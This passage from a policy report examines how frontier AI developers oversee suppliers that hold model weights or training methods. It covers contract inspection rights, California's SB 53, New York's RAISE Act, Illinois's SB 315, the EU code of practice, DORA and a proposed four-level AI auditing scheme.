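A startup that rents machines from a large cloud firm will rarely get inspection terms like these. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. If each sent an inspector for two days a year, the visits would take 20,000 working days, and Fireworks would need about 90 full-time employees to accompany the inspectors. Inspectors might also see other customers' data. The supplier loses little if one small customer leaves, so it has little reason to agree.

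OpenAI's own contracts show how much bargaining power matters. As a customer, OpenAI gets 30 days' notice before a supplier brings in a new sub-supplier to process its data. It can object for any reason and choose among several remedies, such as making the supplier drop the plan. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), its own customers' only remedy for an objection not resolved within 30 days was to end the affected services and get a refund of prepaid fees. Google reserves the right to run penetration tests on its suppliers, while its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* lets customers review security documents.

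A small customer can still do several things:

- It can read the supplier's full SOC 2 report and check the scope, period and exceptions.
- It can join other customers in a shared audit. European banks and insurers already do this with large cloud firms through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.
- It can negotiate only for early incident notice and a current list of sub-suppliers, which cost the supplier far less than an inspection.
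- It can test its own side, including its keys, storage settings and alerts, and send the supplier less data.

Customers can also ask a supplier for evidence that it keeps its published promises. OpenAI's *Security Measures*, a document for its business customers, states that "All third parties undergo a formal vendor assessment process". A customer could name three of OpenAI's sub-suppliers and ask when each was last assessed. The document's version number suggests it dates from November 2024, a year before OpenAI dropped Mixpanel. If the statement was accurate, Mixpanel had presumably been assessed too.

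### What laws on frontier AI require

The new American state laws apply to companies that train the largest models, and they affect suppliers only indirectly. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An intruder at a hosting firm is an external party, so the law implies that developers should pay some attention to suppliers. But the requirement covers only weights, so it would not apply to training methods leaked from a data vendor such as Mercor.

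SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but sets no minimum level. However, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a framework promised a yearly audit of every supplier that stores weights, the state could enforce that promise, which also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Outside testers appear in the law only as people who check the developer. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists what a framework must cover, including the use of third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The list does not include the testers' own security, which turned out to matter when models reached real companies from Irregular's test environment.

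Few supplier breaches would have to be reported under SB 53. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stealing the weights from a hosting firm would not meet that part of the definition if nobody was hurt.

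New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists similar contents for the frameworks under the act, including the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions suppliers or audits. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement from the final version and kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

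The New York law also excludes companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models from its definition of "frontier developer", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hosting firm could therefore store a developer's most valuable weights and have no duties under the act, so the developer would have to impose any duties by contract.

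Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement applies to developers and covers their suppliers at most by implication. An auditor who examines how a developer protects its weights should ask who else stores them, but may have no right to inspect those firms.

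Europe's general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. They also commit to keep a register of every device and location where they store those weights. A complete register would have to include machines at hosting firms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model, including theft of its weights.

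| Rule | Are suppliers named? | Outside audit of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Implied | None, but developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Implied | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Implied at most | Every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Contractors are named and hosting firms implied | Outside security reviews where needed |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluation as one of its main tools. SB 53 followed the report's advice on publishing information more closely than its advice on verifying it.

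### How the EU regulates banks' technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European financial law that has applied since January 2025, regulates technology suppliers directly. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the financial firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator inspect the supplier, and it must provide for an orderly exit. A bank can therefore tell a cloud firm that the law requires these terms, which helps even small banks get them.

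European regulators also designate some suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector. They named 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators can demand information from these firms, inspect their sites and fine them for refusing. They can recommend changes but cannot directly order a supplier to make them.

Some AI developers may have to meet DORA's requirements as suppliers. If a bank uses a developer's model for an important function, the bank's contract should allow audits of the developer and set conditions for subcontractors that support the service. Those subcontractors could include the firm hosting the model, but probably not a data vendor that helped to train it.

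An AI law similar to DORA could designate a data vendor or testing firm that serves most of the large developers. One inspection could then replace several, and the inspector wouldn't need any developer's permission. But DORA was written mainly to keep financial services running. A law to protect training methods would need different tests, and the regulator would need staff who could recognize a valuable method in a grading guide.

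### Audits of developers and the four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the leading AI developers by independent experts. The auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with accepted standards. The audits would cover theft of models and user data, misuse, unintended model behavior, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm.

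The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. The last column of the table is inferred from the level descriptions.

| Level | What Brundage and colleagues propose | Likely reach into a supplier program |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mostly assess a particular system. | The auditor reads the developer's account of the suppliers behind that system. |
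| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with more internal access, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company. | The auditor checks the supplier list against payment and login records, then reads a sample of past reviews. |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination. Not yet feasible. | The auditor repeats some tests at suppliers that hold weights or training methods. |
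| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible. | The auditor looks for suppliers and copies of weights that the developer has not disclosed. |

At AAL-2, an auditor could find that nobody had reviewed a data vendor. To find that the vendor's contractors share passwords, the auditor would usually need to run a test at the vendor, which the contracts may not allow. Under OpenAI's general terms, only OpenAI or an auditor it designates may inspect a supplier, and only to confirm compliance with those terms. OpenAI could designate an outside auditor, but OpenAI would then control the visit. Developers could solve this by adding a clause now that gives any independent auditor examining the developer the same right to inspect suppliers.

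Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to expire when those assumptions stop being true. A finding that three firms store a developer's weights would expire when a fourth received a copy. Serious incidents and major releases would prompt new reviews, and automated monitoring would cover settings that change often.

If ten developers each have five suppliers, and each supplier needs 20 days of testing a year, the testing takes 1,000 days of skilled work before anyone audits the developers themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose automating procedures where possible and saving deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance. They also want insurers and government buyers to give developers reasons to pay for audits. These measures would make audits easier to afford, but auditors would still be scarce,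 and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that training many more without lowering quality will be hard.

A fixed list of requirements encourages developers to prepare only for what is on the list. The proposal would let auditors choose their own methods and change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors of public companies. The audit firm BF Borgers reportedly faced minimal consequences for years under that board's oversight, so a new body would need to act faster when its inspections find poor audits.

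**Auditors paid by the companies they audit.** An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. The accusations against Delve arose in a market where suppliers buy their own reports, and suppliers in Microsoft's program also pay their assessors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Standard terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. The researchers also say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

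People who propose audits can also have an interest in them. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and several other researchers work for organizations that assess AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendation on auditing protocols could expand Irregular's market. Irregular could also audit developers that already buy its tests, so rules on financial ties should cover testing contracts as well as audit fees.

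An auditor who examines several developers would collect a list of each one's weaknesses, which would be valuable to thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarize material too sensitive to share directly. The public would get a redacted report, while the full version would go to the developer's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators. These rules reduce what an auditor takes away, but every full report is another document to protect. The auditing firm would also be a supplier with access to some of the developer's most sensitive information, so the developer would have to review it as well.
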